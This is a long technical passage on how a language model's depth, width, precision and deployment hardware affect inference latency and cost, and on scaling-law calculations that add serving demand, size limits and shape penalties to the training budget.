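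These results show a weakness in the formula, which adds the overhead to the time the chip spends on its own work. The two partly overlap because the CPU can launch operations while the chip is still busy. Without that overlap, doubling the width would have lengthened the run. For a small model on a fast chip, the time per token is therefore closer to the larger of the two than to their sum, and halving the layers can nearly halve it. For a large model on a slow chip, the overhead may add nothing to the time per token.

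More recent measurements confirm that overhead depends on how many operations a model launches and hardly at all on their size. Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *TaxBreak*, traced the launches of several models on H100 and H200 chips. Llama 3.2 1B launched about 850 operations per token and Llama 3.2 3B about 1,540. Their overheads on the H200 were 10.2 and 18.8 milliseconds per token, or about 12 microseconds per launch for both. Raising GPT-2's batch size from 1 to 16 increased the chip's computing time from 1.7 to 15.4 milliseconds, but increased the overhead only from 5.0 to 5.5.

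These tests used PyTorch's ordinary mode, which launches operations one by one. Software built for serving many users has moved away from it. In version 0.6.0 of vLLM, a widely used serving program, vLLM's developers found that slow CPU code was making the chip wait. They had assumed that running the model would take much longer than the CPU's part. By default, NVIDIA's *Overlap Scheduler* now processes the results of one step while the chip works on the next.

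A post on the vLLM forum, *How to control number of CPUs used for GPU inference?*, puts the H100's GPU time for Llama 8B as low as about 5 milliseconds per step. If that is for 16-bit parameters, it is within a few percent of the minimum time needed to read them from memory, so a shallower model of the same size would save almost no GPU time on a single chip. The CPU work, such as scheduling requests and turning tokens back into text, is the same for every shape.

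Other evidence suggests that depth still matters with compiled software, which merges operations before running them. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) compares two 4-billion-parameter models made from Llama 3.1 8B, one by removing layers and the other by narrowing them. On an H100 with NVIDIA's optimised serving software and batches of 64, the model with fewer layers averaged 2.7 times the throughput of the 8B model, and the narrower one 1.8 times. In *Shallow-π* (2026), which studies models that control robots, removing layers cut latency after compilation far more than shortening the input did, most clearly on the H100. Removing layers also removes parameters, however, so this second comparison does not isolate shape.

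CUDA Graphs also leave the CPU with some work. In *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested a recent version of vLLM with all its standard optimisations switched on, and the CPU still had to start the recorded sequence at every token. When too few CPU cores served several chips, some chips started late and the others had to wait, which made exchanges between chips take up to 3.5 times as long. Adding CPU cores shortened the time to the first token by a factor of 1.5 to 7.

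The gain from a shallow shape also depends on the batch size. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) compares two route-planning models, one with 12 layers of width 512 and the other with 24 layers of width 256. The deeper model needs about half the arithmetic, but it was slower in batches of 50 because its layers must run in order. It was faster in batches above 100 because it has half the parameters. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) tests shapes from 1 layer of width 125 to 10 layers of width 40, all with 100,000 parameters, and the shallow models were significantly faster. Models this small have hardly any parameters to read, so they are close to the best case for a shallow shape.

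### A large model on many chips

A developer can read parameters faster by splitting the model over several chips, each of which reads its own share. The chips then have to combine their results several times per layer. Epoch AI's theoretical model of inference describes this trade-off. It searches over batch sizes and numbers of chips to find the highest speed available at each price. In its simplest form, at short context lengths, the time per token is

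layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√chips − 1) + N × bytes per parameter / (chips × memory bandwidth)

The 4 is the number of matrix multiplications that must run one after another in a layer, each followed by an exchange between chips. With more chips, the second term shrinks but the first grows. There is therefore a best number of chips, even for a provider with unlimited money. Setting the derivative to zero gives the shortest possible time for large models:

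minimum time ≈ 3 × (layers × 4 × 1 µs)^(2/3) × (N × bytes per parameter / memory bandwidth)^(1/3)

At constant N, the time is proportional to the number of layers to the power of 2/3, so halving the layers cuts it by about 37 percent. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, Epoch AI calculates a maximum of 234 tokens per second on 26 H100s. The same calculation for a 40-layer model of equal size gives about 360 tokens per second on 41 chips. PaLM, a family of Google models, runs its attention and feed-forward blocks side by side on the same input, which can reduce the exchanges per layer from four to two. In this formula, that saves as much time as halving the number of layers.

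Epoch AI's rule that latency grows with the square root of N follows from the same formula if the number of layers grows as N^(1/4), which is roughly true of Hoffmann and colleagues' models. The rule therefore assumes a particular shape for each size. If a builder instead keeps the number of layers fixed and adds only width, the formula predicts that latency grows as the cube root of N.

For models with ordinary shapes, the square-root rule works well. Google's best times for PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaling up from the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

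In the formula, the time falls with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth shortens the time by only about 20 percent. Epoch AI tested this against Groq's chips, which can read up to 80 terabytes per second, about 24 times as much as an H100. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, so the formula predicts a speedup of about 2.9 times. Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips.

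Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, modelled the limits of current and future hardware with a similar formula. They assumed three exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds on fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds on larger systems. Their results for Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers, show how the balance changes with the number of chips:

| Chips | Tokens per second for one user | Time per token (ms) | Time in exchanges (ms) | Time saved with half the layers |
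|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86 | 11.6 | 0.08 | under 1% |
| 128 | 776 | 1.29 | 0.57 | 22% |

On eight chips, memory reads take up nearly all the time, so shape barely matters. On 128 chips, each chip has much less to read, and exchanges between chips take up 44 percent of the time.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumed delay per exchange. Davies and colleagues left out software overhead and chose delays that only specialised hardware has reached. Epoch AI's more detailed model instead uses figures from NVIDIA's communication software. On one eight-chip server, it adds about 9 microseconds per exchange and 4 microseconds per launch, or 52 microseconds per layer, compared with 0.6 for Davies and colleagues. With 126 layers, the delay comes to 6.6 milliseconds per token. Halving the layers would then save about 18 percent even on eight chips.

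### The memory budget

Shape also affects how many conversations fit in a chip's memory. Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 of the H100's 80 gigabytes. With 8 key-value heads of length 128 in each of its 32 layers, the cache needs 131 kilobytes per token, or 1.07 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. The remaining 64 gigabytes hold 59 such conversations if we ignore working memory. If the 16-layer version keeps the same ratio of query heads to key-value heads, its cache needs only about 93 kilobytes per token, and 84 conversations fit.

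For large models, the cache can take up more memory than the parameters. Davies and colleagues calculate that one conversation of 64,000 tokens needs 15.75 gigabytes of cache in Llama 3 405B. Thirty-two such conversations need 504 gigabytes, while the parameters take up about 377.

At long contexts, reading the caches can also take longer than reading the parameters. Epoch AI calculates that Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, needs 36 gigabytes of cache reads for each new token at a context of 100,000 tokens. The parameters take up 244 gigabytes, so in a batch of more than seven requests, the chip reads more cache than parameters. At two dollars per hour for an H100, the cache reads alone cost about six dollars per million tokens.

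Epoch AI estimates that without grouped-query attention, a chip serving very long contexts can use less than 1 percent of its arithmetic capacity. Mistral Large 2 has 12 query heads for each key-value head. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version of the keys and values, so its cache takes about 60 kilobytes per token, compared with 360 for Mistral Large 2. The compression makes attention require more arithmetic, so DeepSeek-V3 can run into the chip's arithmetic limit at long contexts.

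Long contexts also slow a model more than the formula predicts. When Chen lengthened the context of Llama 3.1 8B from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens on the H100, the memory floor rose by 0.55 milliseconds, but the measured time rose by 10 milliseconds.

Lower numerical precision shrinks the parameters. With 4-bit parameters, the memory reads in the worked example fall from 4.9 to about 1.3 milliseconds, while the overhead stays the same. By the low estimate, halving the layers then saves about 37 percent instead of 21. This assumes the software reads a quarter as much memory, but Chen found that some programs fall far short of that reduction. On the L4, Qwen-2.5-7B took 62 milliseconds per token at 16 bits. Three programs running it at about 4 bits took 59, 45 and 17 milliseconds.

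On many chips, lower precision helps less, because memory reads are a smaller part of the time. Epoch AI's model gives these figures for Llama 3 70B on H100s, at the mix of speed and price it expects providers to choose:

| Bits per parameter | Tokens per second for one user | Price per million tokens | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83 | $0.70 | 13 |
| 8 | 99 | $0.37 | 7 |
| 4 | 122 | $0.23 | 4 |

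Batching reduces the overhead per request because one launch serves every request in the batch. When Chen went from one request to four on the H100, each request's time per token with CUDA Graphs rose from 11.78 to 14.75 milliseconds, so throughput grew 3.2-fold. The speedup from CUDA Graphs fell from 26 to 11 percent, and to 4 percent at a context of 16,384 tokens. On a busy server with long conversations, a shallow model therefore helps mainly because its cache is smaller.

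Speculative decoding lets a large model produce more than one token per pass. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one, so the output has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Epoch AI estimated that large Llama models accept 70 to 90 percent of the tokens drafted by smaller ones. With five drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80 percent, its formula gives about 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model. For Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI's model predicts a rise from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a slightly higher price.

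This makes the shape of the small model more important. The large model's memory reads, overhead and exchanges now serve several tokens at once, so removing a layer from it saves less time per token. The small model still drafts its tokens one by one, and it has so few parameters that overhead takes up much of its time.

### How far a timing can be trusted

All these savings depend on the machine and its software. *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures* (2025) reports that the bottleneck moved from the CPU to the GPU at a batch size of about 8 on systems with an H100 or A100, and at about 32 on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one unit. The CPU matters even when the GPU hardly changes. Vellaisamy and colleagues found 10 to 29 percent less overhead on a server with an H200 and a newer CPU than on one with an H100, even though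 the H200 ran at a lower clock speed.

A faster GPU can make shape more important, because it finishes its work sooner while the overhead stays the same. Llama 3.1 8B reached 78 percent of the speed that memory bandwidth would allow on the L4, but 30 percent on the faster H100. The number of layers also doesn't predict overhead well for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks. In tests by Vellaisamy and colleagues, these models launched 8 to 11 times as many operations per token as Llama 3.2 1B.

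A network with random parameters runs as fast as a trained one of the same dimensions, so a builder can measure the speed of many shapes on the target machine before training any of them. Fernandez and colleagues fed their models random tokens for such timings. Timings don't measure the loss each shape would reach after training. Finding that requires either training each shape or using a law fitted to such training runs.

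## Recalculations that keep the loss law and change the budget

The fitted curve L(N, D) doesn't include a training budget, so a builder can keep the curve and replace the fixed training compute with another constraint. Researchers have done this by counting inference as well as training in the budget, and by capping the model's size in parameters or bytes.

### Adding the cost of serving users

Hoffmann and colleagues remarked that running a finished model also takes substantial compute, but they left it out of their budget. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put it in. They start from the loss ℓ that a developer wants to reach and look for the model that reaches it with the least compute over its lifetime:

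minimise 6ND + 2N × D_inf, subject to L(N, D) = ℓ

D_inf is the total number of tokens the model will process and generate for its users. Each one needs only a forward pass, which takes 2N operations instead of the 6N needed in training.

One percent more training tokens adds one percent to the training compute. One percent more parameters adds one percent to both the training and the serving compute, so it has to lower the loss by more to be worthwhile. At the cheapest point,

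αA/N^α = (1 + D_inf/3D) × βB/D^β

If nobody uses the model, the bracket equals 1 and the equation gives the compute-optimal split. If users consume three times as many tokens as the model trained on, the bracket equals 2, and the best model is smaller and trains for longer than the compute-optimal one. The equations have no general closed-form solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved them numerically.

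Sardana, Portes and Doubov's blog post about the work, *How Long Should You Train Your Language Model?*, describes a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to consume 2 trillion tokens. The best choice is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.1 times as many tokens. Training takes somewhat more compute, but serving takes 46 percent less, so total compute falls by 17 percent.

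These figures use the original constants, under which the 13-billion-parameter model trains on 577 billion tokens, or 44 per parameter. Under the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, it trains on about 260 billion. With the refitted constants, the best model has about 6 billion parameters and the saving is 29 percent. Serving makes up more of the total because the training run is shorter.

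Sardana and colleagues also did the calculation in dollars, because a chip uses far less of its capacity when serving users than when training. They assumed that it performs 50 percent of its possible operations during training and 1 percent when writing output tokens, mainly because it has to wait for memory. They also assumed that a request has 70 input tokens and 215 output tokens, the averages in a large set of real chatbot conversations. With their chip prices and 8-bit parameters for serving, writing one token costs about as much as training on six.

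This is why their advice to train smaller models for longer applies once demand reaches about a billion requests. At 1.5 billion requests, a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model saves 17 percent by training a 16-billion-parameter model on 3.35 trillion tokens. The same demand would hardly matter if it were counted in operations, because its roughly 430 billion tokens raise the bracket in the equation to only 1.09 for the 30-billion-parameter model.

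The difference between the two measures persists at higher demand. In each row below, all three models have the same predicted loss:

| Tokens served | Compute-optimal for training alone | Fewest operations in total | Lowest cost in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 7B on 276 billion tokens | 5.4B on 367 billion | 2.9B on 929 billion |
| 5 trillion | 30B on 1.56 trillion | 16.4B on 3.27 trillion | 8.6B on 12.1 trillion |
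| 10 trillion | 70B on 4.26 trillion | 41.6B on 7.92 trillion | 21.5B on 27 trillion |

The cheapest model in the second row trains on about 1,400 tokens per parameter and costs 58 percent less than the 30-billion-parameter model, while the model with the fewest operations saves 16 percent of the compute. Both calculations require a developer to forecast demand before training, and both assume that demand does not depend on model size. Sardana and colleagues note, however, that a smaller model of equal quality may attract more use because it answers faster.

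### Training at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

Hoffmann and colleagues ran most of their experiments below about 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues tested whether models keep improving far beyond that by training 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Only the smallest model was trained on 10,000 tokens per parameter. The 2.5-billion-parameter model was trained on up to 500, and the 6-billion-parameter model only on 20.

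Sardana and colleagues found that the loss kept falling at every ratio of training tokens to parameters they tried, though each further drop took many more tokens than the last. Average scores on a broad set of question-answering and reasoning tests also rose. They found no sign of the threshold Harm de Vries had suggested in 2023, about 30 percent of the compute-optimal size, below which a model could never match the compute-optimal one however long it trained.

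The 2022 formula does imply a minimum model size, but a lower one. Even with unlimited data, the loss of a model with N parameters cannot fall below E + A/N^α. Setting this limit equal to the loss of a compute-optimal model shows that a model with less than about a tenth as many parameters can never match that loss. With the refitted constants, the threshold is about 15 percent.

Sardana and colleagues also found from their 47 runs that a law fitted only at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overstated the gain from extra tokens. They fitted the 2022 formula first to the runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, then to larger and larger portions of their data, and the curve became flatter as they included more of the long runs. For a run that grows from 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens, the constants from the short runs predict a drop in loss of about 0.25 nats, nearly twice the drop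 of about 0.14 predicted by the constants from all the runs.

Hoffmann's published constants give a drop of 0.16 for the same step, much closer to the fit on all the data. The agreement may be partly luck, because those constants were fitted to models with a somewhat different architecture, trained on different text. None of the fits matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model. Sardana and colleagues concluded that the formula is not flexible enough to describe very small and larger models together.

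### A limit on size

Adding up lifetime compute suits a developer who pays for every operation, but under a latency limit, a model that is too slow is unusable regardless of cost. If memory reads take up most of the time, the limit sets a maximum model size. In 5 milliseconds, for example, an H100 can read 16.75 gigabytes, or 8.4 billion parameters at two bytes each, before any overhead.

Suppose that a builder has a training budget C and can use at most N_max parameters. If N_max lies below the compute-optimal size, the loss is still falling when N reaches the limit. The best choice is therefore the largest model allowed, and all of the training budget goes into tokens:

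N = N_max, D = C/(6 × N_max)

The ratio of tokens to parameters is then C/(6 × N_max²). It depends on the budget and the limit, and no longer on the constants of the loss law. The ratio returns to 20 only if the limit is loose enough for the compute-optimal model to meet it.

Take a limit of 8 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model trains on 160 billion tokens, and Hoffmann's formula gives

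L = 1.69 + 406.4/(8 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.6 × 10¹¹)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.17 + 0.30 = 2.16

With 15 trillion tokens, the last term shrinks to 0.08 and the loss falls to 1.95. This run takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, 94 times as many as the shorter one. Without the size limit, the lowest loss for the same compute would be 1.92, with about 36 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens.

By this formula, the size limit costs less than 0.03 nats, and the limited model has less than a quarter of the parameters. The penalty looks larger in training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* works out how much compute a run with the best split needs to reach a given loss under Hoffmann's constants:

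C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore implies that a compute-optimal model would reach the 8-billion-parameter model's loss of 1.95 with about 3.6 × 10²³ training operations, half of what the size-limited run uses. That compute-optimal model has about 26 billion parameters, so the builder uses twice the training compute to get a model less than a third as large.

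The refitted constants give a less favourable result:

| Model | Loss, original constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 8B on 160 billion tokens | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| 8B on 15 trillion tokens | 1.95 | 2.02 |
| Best split of the larger compute | 1.92 (36B on 3.3 trillion) | 1.97 (81B on 1.5 trillion) |
| 8B on unlimited tokens | 1.86 | 1.99 |

The two versions agree at 160 billion tokens, where Hoffmann and colleagues had data, and differ by 0.07 nats at 15 trillion. With the refitted constants, the size limit raises the loss by about 0.05 nats, and a compute-optimal model could match the 8-billion-parameter one with less than a fifth of its training compute. Of the constants, Besiroglu and colleagues found that E and β differed significantly from the published values. β sets how quickly the data penalty shrinks, so it matters most at large token counts such as 15 trillion.

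The formula has no stopping point for training, because every extra token lowers the loss, but the gains become small. Doubling the 15 trillion tokens would lower the loss by 0.015 nats with the original constants and 0.007 with the refitted ones. Both are far less than the variation of about 0.05 nats that Kaplan and colleagues found between runs of a small model.

### How far the fitted curve reaches

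The 8-billion-parameter run lies well outside the data used to fit the formula. It uses 240 times the compute of the largest of Hoffmann's nine equal-compute budgets. It also has 1,875 tokens per parameter, while the ratios in Hoffmann's runs range from 0.036 to 341, according to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*.

That 2026 study explains why the range of ratios matters. Suppose that every run in an experiment uses the same ratio k, so that D = kN. The formula becomes

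L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

Since α and β are nearly equal, the size and data penalties shrink at almost the same rate as the models grow. The fit can then determine their sum accurately, but not how much each contributes. If it assigns too much to data, its errors cancel at ratio k but not at a higher ratio, where the law overestimates the benefit of extra tokens.

The study proposes a test of whether an experiment covers enough ratios to separate the two penalties. Of 24 published experiments, 11 pass. Hoffmann's passes comfortably, with 151 different ratios. Its constants are therefore reasonably well separated within its own range, and the main risk is in applying them at ratios more than five times its highest.

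To measure the effect, the study trained about 1,900 small models of 5 to 77 million parameters. Some fits used runs at 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5, and others used a grid in which size and data varied independently. The grid fits predicted unseen runs better in 97 percent of comparisons, with about a third less error on average. For the same kind of model trained on Wikipedia text, the fixed-ratio fit implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, while the grid fit gave C^0.68. The grid's advantage is less clear for larger models. When the study resampled ten public sets of runs, the better-spread selections came out ahead in only about half of the comparisons.

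Extrapolating across a large gap in compute is also unreliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to the lower-compute runs in Hoffmann's own data and used it to predict the higher-compute runs, with a 50-fold gap between the two groups. The formula fits the whole dataset well, but it predicted the held-out runs poorly, and its errors grew as the gap widened. Mlodozeniec and Frei similarly found that equally good fits diverge widely at 300 times the largest compute.

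One direct test of extrapolation to high ratios of tokens per parameter found milder errors. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted two versions of the law to 85 of Porian and colleagues' models, then trained 21 new models on many more tokens per parameter. The predictions for the new models were off by 2.8 and 8.4 percent on average, and both versions were somewhat too optimistic. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

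Roberts and colleagues studied a different budget, in which a model makes several attempts at each question. Making k attempts with an N-parameter model takes 2Nk operations per token, so a smaller model can make more attempts for the same compute. With equal budgets for training and serving, a 37-million-parameter model could make 27 attempts and a 455-million-parameter model only two. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the small overtrained model answered 49.9 percent of questions correctly, and the larger model, the best of the compute-optimal ones, answered 27.3 percent. A question counted as correct if any attempt was right, so the gain is available only to a developer who can recognise the correct attempt.

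### A memory limit in bytes

The number of parameters that fit in a chip's memory depends on their *precision*, the number of bits used to store each one. *Quantization* means rounding parameters to fewer bits. An H100 that can read 8.4 billion 16-bit parameters in 5 milliseconds can read about 33 billion 4-bit parameters in the same time. A limit on latency or memory is therefore closer to a limit on N × bits per parameter than on N.

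Equal bytes do not guarantee equal speed. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) measured several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model at different precisions:

| Model | Bits per parameter | Parameters (GB) | Time per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 15.3 | 9.9 |
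| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 15.3 | 8.7 |

The 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits was slightly faster than the 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. But at about 4 and 8 gigabytes, the model with more parameters was 40 to 50 percent slower, although it used slightly less memory.

To choose between more parameters and more bits, a builder needs a loss law that includes precision. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted an influential early one to 465 training runs with models of 30 to 220 million parameters. They kept the 2022 formula but replaced N with an effective parameter count. If only the parameters have low precision during training, this is

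N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where P is the number of bits and γ a fitted constant. The first few bits add a lot to N_eff, and later ones add little.

Kumar and colleagues also measured the effect of training at 16 bits and rounding the parameters afterwards. Rounding raised the loss, and the increase grew roughly as a power of the ratio D/N. They suggested that a model trained on more data packs more information into each parameter, so rounding does more damage. Past some number of tokens, further training made the rounded model worse. For a size-limited model, this conflicts with the advice to train for as long as the budget allows.

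For training, they assumed that compute is proportional to N × D × P and found that 7 to 8 bits were best at any budget. If a size limit fixes N in advance, the best precision under their law rises slowly with compute. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) similarly found that the most compute-efficient precision rises with the amount of training data when compute is limited.

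With an improved training method, *QuEST* (2025) lowered the earlier figure of 7 to 8 bits to 4, which it found slightly better than 3 bits and better than any higher precision. It fitted its law only to runs with 100 tokens per parameter, so it offers little evidence about heavily overtrained models.

Developers can also avoid much of the damage from rounding through *quantization-aware training*, in which the model computes its predictions with rounded parameters while it is still learning. In *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, Dremov, Grangier and colleagues (2025) ran 757 such experiments, each of which began at full precision and switched to rounded parameters partway through. They trained their smallest model, with 86 million parameters, on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 16,000 per parameter. In their fitted law, more tokens in either phase always lower the loss. The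 rounded phase should take up a larger share of training as tokens per parameter increase. At 1 bit, a developer who always gives that phase 10 percent of training can waste about half of the compute.

Dremov and colleagues found that at a fixed memory size, the best precision falls as training compute grows. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite trend because they held the number of parameters fixed. With fixed memory, a developer can use extra compute to train more parameters at fewer bits each, but with a fixed number of parameters, lowering the precision only reduces the model's effective size.

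*1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 1 bit, comparing models of 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit, which take up about the same memory. The 1-bit model did best on tests that require written answers. The paper's scaling law uses the same effective parameter count as Kumar's. With memory fixed, that formula favours the lowest precision whatever the value of γ, so the trained models are better evidence than the law. At equal training tokens, the 31-billion-parameter model takes nearly eight times as much training compute as the 4-billion one. It also needs nearly eight times as much arithmetic per output token, so a busy server reaches the chip's arithmetic limit sooner.

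The best precision also depends on the task. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) tested reasoning models at fixed memory and found that 4 bits generally worked best for knowledge-based questions. For mathematics, 8 bits worked best for models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, while 8 and 16 bits worked about equally well for larger ones.

Other designs change how much a model can do per byte. Mixture-of-experts models store many parameters that each token skips, yet *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) concludes from more than 280 runs that they can use memory more efficiently than dense models. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) also considers running the same layers more than once. Under its law, with a fixed training budget and 3 gigabytes for parameters, the best model has 1 billion active parameters and 8 experts, and runs its layers twice.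 With 10 gigabytes, the best model has 1.6 billion active parameters and 16 experts, and runs its layers once. A second pass takes no extra memory for parameters, but it doubles the number of sequential steps per token. A tight memory limit can therefore favour more depth than a tight latency limit would.

### Operations in place of time

Except for the looped models, these calculations describe a model by its parameter count and sometimes its precision. Sardana and colleagues count serving as 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, and their cost version multiplies this by a constant to account for wasted capacity. They say they leave latency requirements aside and assume the constant does not depend on the model's size or configuration. On real chips it depends on both, because the software takes time to launch each layer.

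By this measure, the 12-layer model that Bian, Yan and Venkataraman timed would cost about 12 percent more to serve than their 24-layer one, yet it ran in little more than half the time. Among the models they tested, latency differed by a factor of up to 3.5 at the same size.

The loss formula also ignores the model's shape. Sardana and colleagues trained six model sizes with one shape each, and the aspect ratios ranged from 43 to 128. Their runs can show how loss changes with size and training tokens for models of roughly those proportions, but they cannot separate the effect of depth from that of width. For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives the same loss for 32 layers of width 4,096 as for 16 layers of width 5,800, even though the shallower model would take an estimated 21 to 35 percent less time per token on an H100.

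## What theory says about the best depth and width

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has one penalty, A/N^α, for a model's limited size. Several theories split this term into one penalty for limited width and another for limited depth. With both penalties, a builder can calculate the best shape for a given size and how much loss any other shape would add.

### Depth that grows with the logarithm of width

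Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) studied how well a stack of attention layers can relate one part of its input to another. Hoffmann and colleagues took their starting proportions from this paper, *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*. Levine and colleagues split the input tokens into two equal groups and wrote the network's output as a sum of terms, each a function of the first group times a function of the second. The smallest number of terms needed is the *separation rank*. A rank of 1 means that the network cannot relate the two groups to each other.

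Each layer uses the output of the layer below three times, to make the query, the key and the value. The number of input vectors that the network multiplies together therefore roughly triples with every layer, and the separation rank grows double-exponentially with depth until the width is too small to hold so many combinations. Levine and colleagues proved that this growth ends at about log₃(width) layers. Below that depth, a shallower network needs enormously more width to match a deeper one. Above it, the logarithm of the rank lies between about 0.5 and 2 times width × layers. These bounds are too loose to show which of two networks with equal N is better.

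The theorem concerns what a network can express and not the loss it reaches after training. It also leaves out the normalisation steps and the nonlinear functions. For a width of 4,096 it puts the threshold at fewer than 8 layers, far below the depth of any large model. To locate the change in real transformers, Levine and colleagues trained models with 6 to 48 layers and 1 million to 600 million parameters. For each depth, they found the width at which the next deeper model began to do better at equal N, and fitted

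ln(width) = 5.04 + 0.0555 × layers

The fitted curve is exponential, as the theorem predicts, but the theorem implies a rate of 1.10 per layer, about twenty times the fitted value. The practical advice therefore comes from the experiments. Among the small models tested, deeper ones had higher loss than shallower ones of equal size, which the theory does not predict. Levine and colleagues therefore treated the curve as the best depth for each size.

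Under this rule, the best depth soon almost stops increasing as models get larger. Extrapolating the curve gives 47 layers of width 2,110 at 2.7 billion parameters, 80 layers of width 13,500 at 175 billion, and 95 layers of width 30,100 at 1 trillion. The best ratio of width to depth therefore rises from 45 to 169 to 317. According to this curve, the largest GPT-3 model would be too deep and the smaller ones too shallow.

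### Separate penalties for width and depth

Six years later, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, went back to the Chinchilla losses that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. They looked up the width and number of layers of each model and fitted

L = L₀ + a/width^p + b/layers^q + c/D^r

to 203 runs, after dropping the 40 with the highest losses. The fit gave p = 0.98 ± 0.08, q = 1.2 ± 0.3 and r = 0.30 ± 0.01, and it missed the measured losses by 0.4 percent on average. Both shape exponents are compatible with 1, so each penalty shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to its dimension.

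They explain the depth term as averaging across layers. In Pythia, a family of openly released models, the first and last layers turn a token's vector sharply, while the middle layers each turn it by a similar small angle. That angle shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, and successive changes point in nearly unrelated directions. If each layer estimates the same overall correction and adds an independent error of size 1/layers, the errors add up like a random walk, to about √layers × 1/layers = 1/√layers. Near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error, so the depth term scales as 1/layers.

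Liu and colleagues checked the argument on small networks that learned to imitate a 128-layer one. When the layers of the 128-layer network had unrelated random parameters, the loss fell as 1/layers. When all its layers were identical, so that vectors moved along a smooth path, the exponent on the number of layers rose towards 3 after long training. Language models look more like the first case. But Liu and colleagues proposed the formula without deriving it, and they grant that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

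The width term has a different explanation. A model represents far more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap, and the interference between them falls in inverse proportion to width. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that this mechanism and the averaging fix the exponents for all current language models, and that only the coefficients depend on the data and the architecture. With the exponents held at 1, 1 and 1/3, the Chinchilla losses give

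L = 1.785 + 381/width + 2.98/layers + 1,084/D^(1/3)

### The best ratio at a fixed size

The best shape follows from the two middle terms. Write them as a/width + b/layers. At a fixed N, layers = N/(12 × width²), so the shape-dependent loss is

a/width + 12b × width²/N

The first term falls as the model gets wider, and the second rises because there are fewer layers. Setting the derivative to zero gives

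width = (aN/24b)^(1/3), layers = (b²N/3a²)^(1/3)

Width and depth both grow as the cube root of N, so their ratio is the same at every size:

width/layers = a/(2b)

At this shape the width term is exactly twice the depth term, and their sum shrinks as N^(−1/3), close to Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34. Liu and Gore estimate the best ratio of width to depth as 64 ± 6 for the Chinchilla data and 37 ± 7 for Pythia. For 8 billion parameters, a ratio of 64 means about 55 layers of width 3,490. Levine and colleagues' curve gives almost the same shape at that size, 56 layers of width 3,450, but the two rules diverge quickly for larger and smaller models. At 1 trillion parameters, a constant ratio of 64 gives about 270 layers, while the curve gives 95.

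### How flat the optimum is

Neither 2026 paper contains the arithmetic in this subsection, which only takes their formula a few steps further. Suppose a builder multiplies the best number of layers by k and adjusts the width to keep N constant. The width changes by a factor of 1/√k, so relative to its minimum the shape-dependent loss becomes

(2/3) × √k + 1/(3k)

The last column below applies this to a model of 1.5 billion parameters, whose best shape has a shape-dependent loss of 0.29 nats under the Chinchilla coefficients:

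| Layers, relative to the best number | Aspect ratio | Rise in shape-dependent loss | Rise in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 511 | 67% | 0.19 |
| Half | 181 | 14% | 0.04 |
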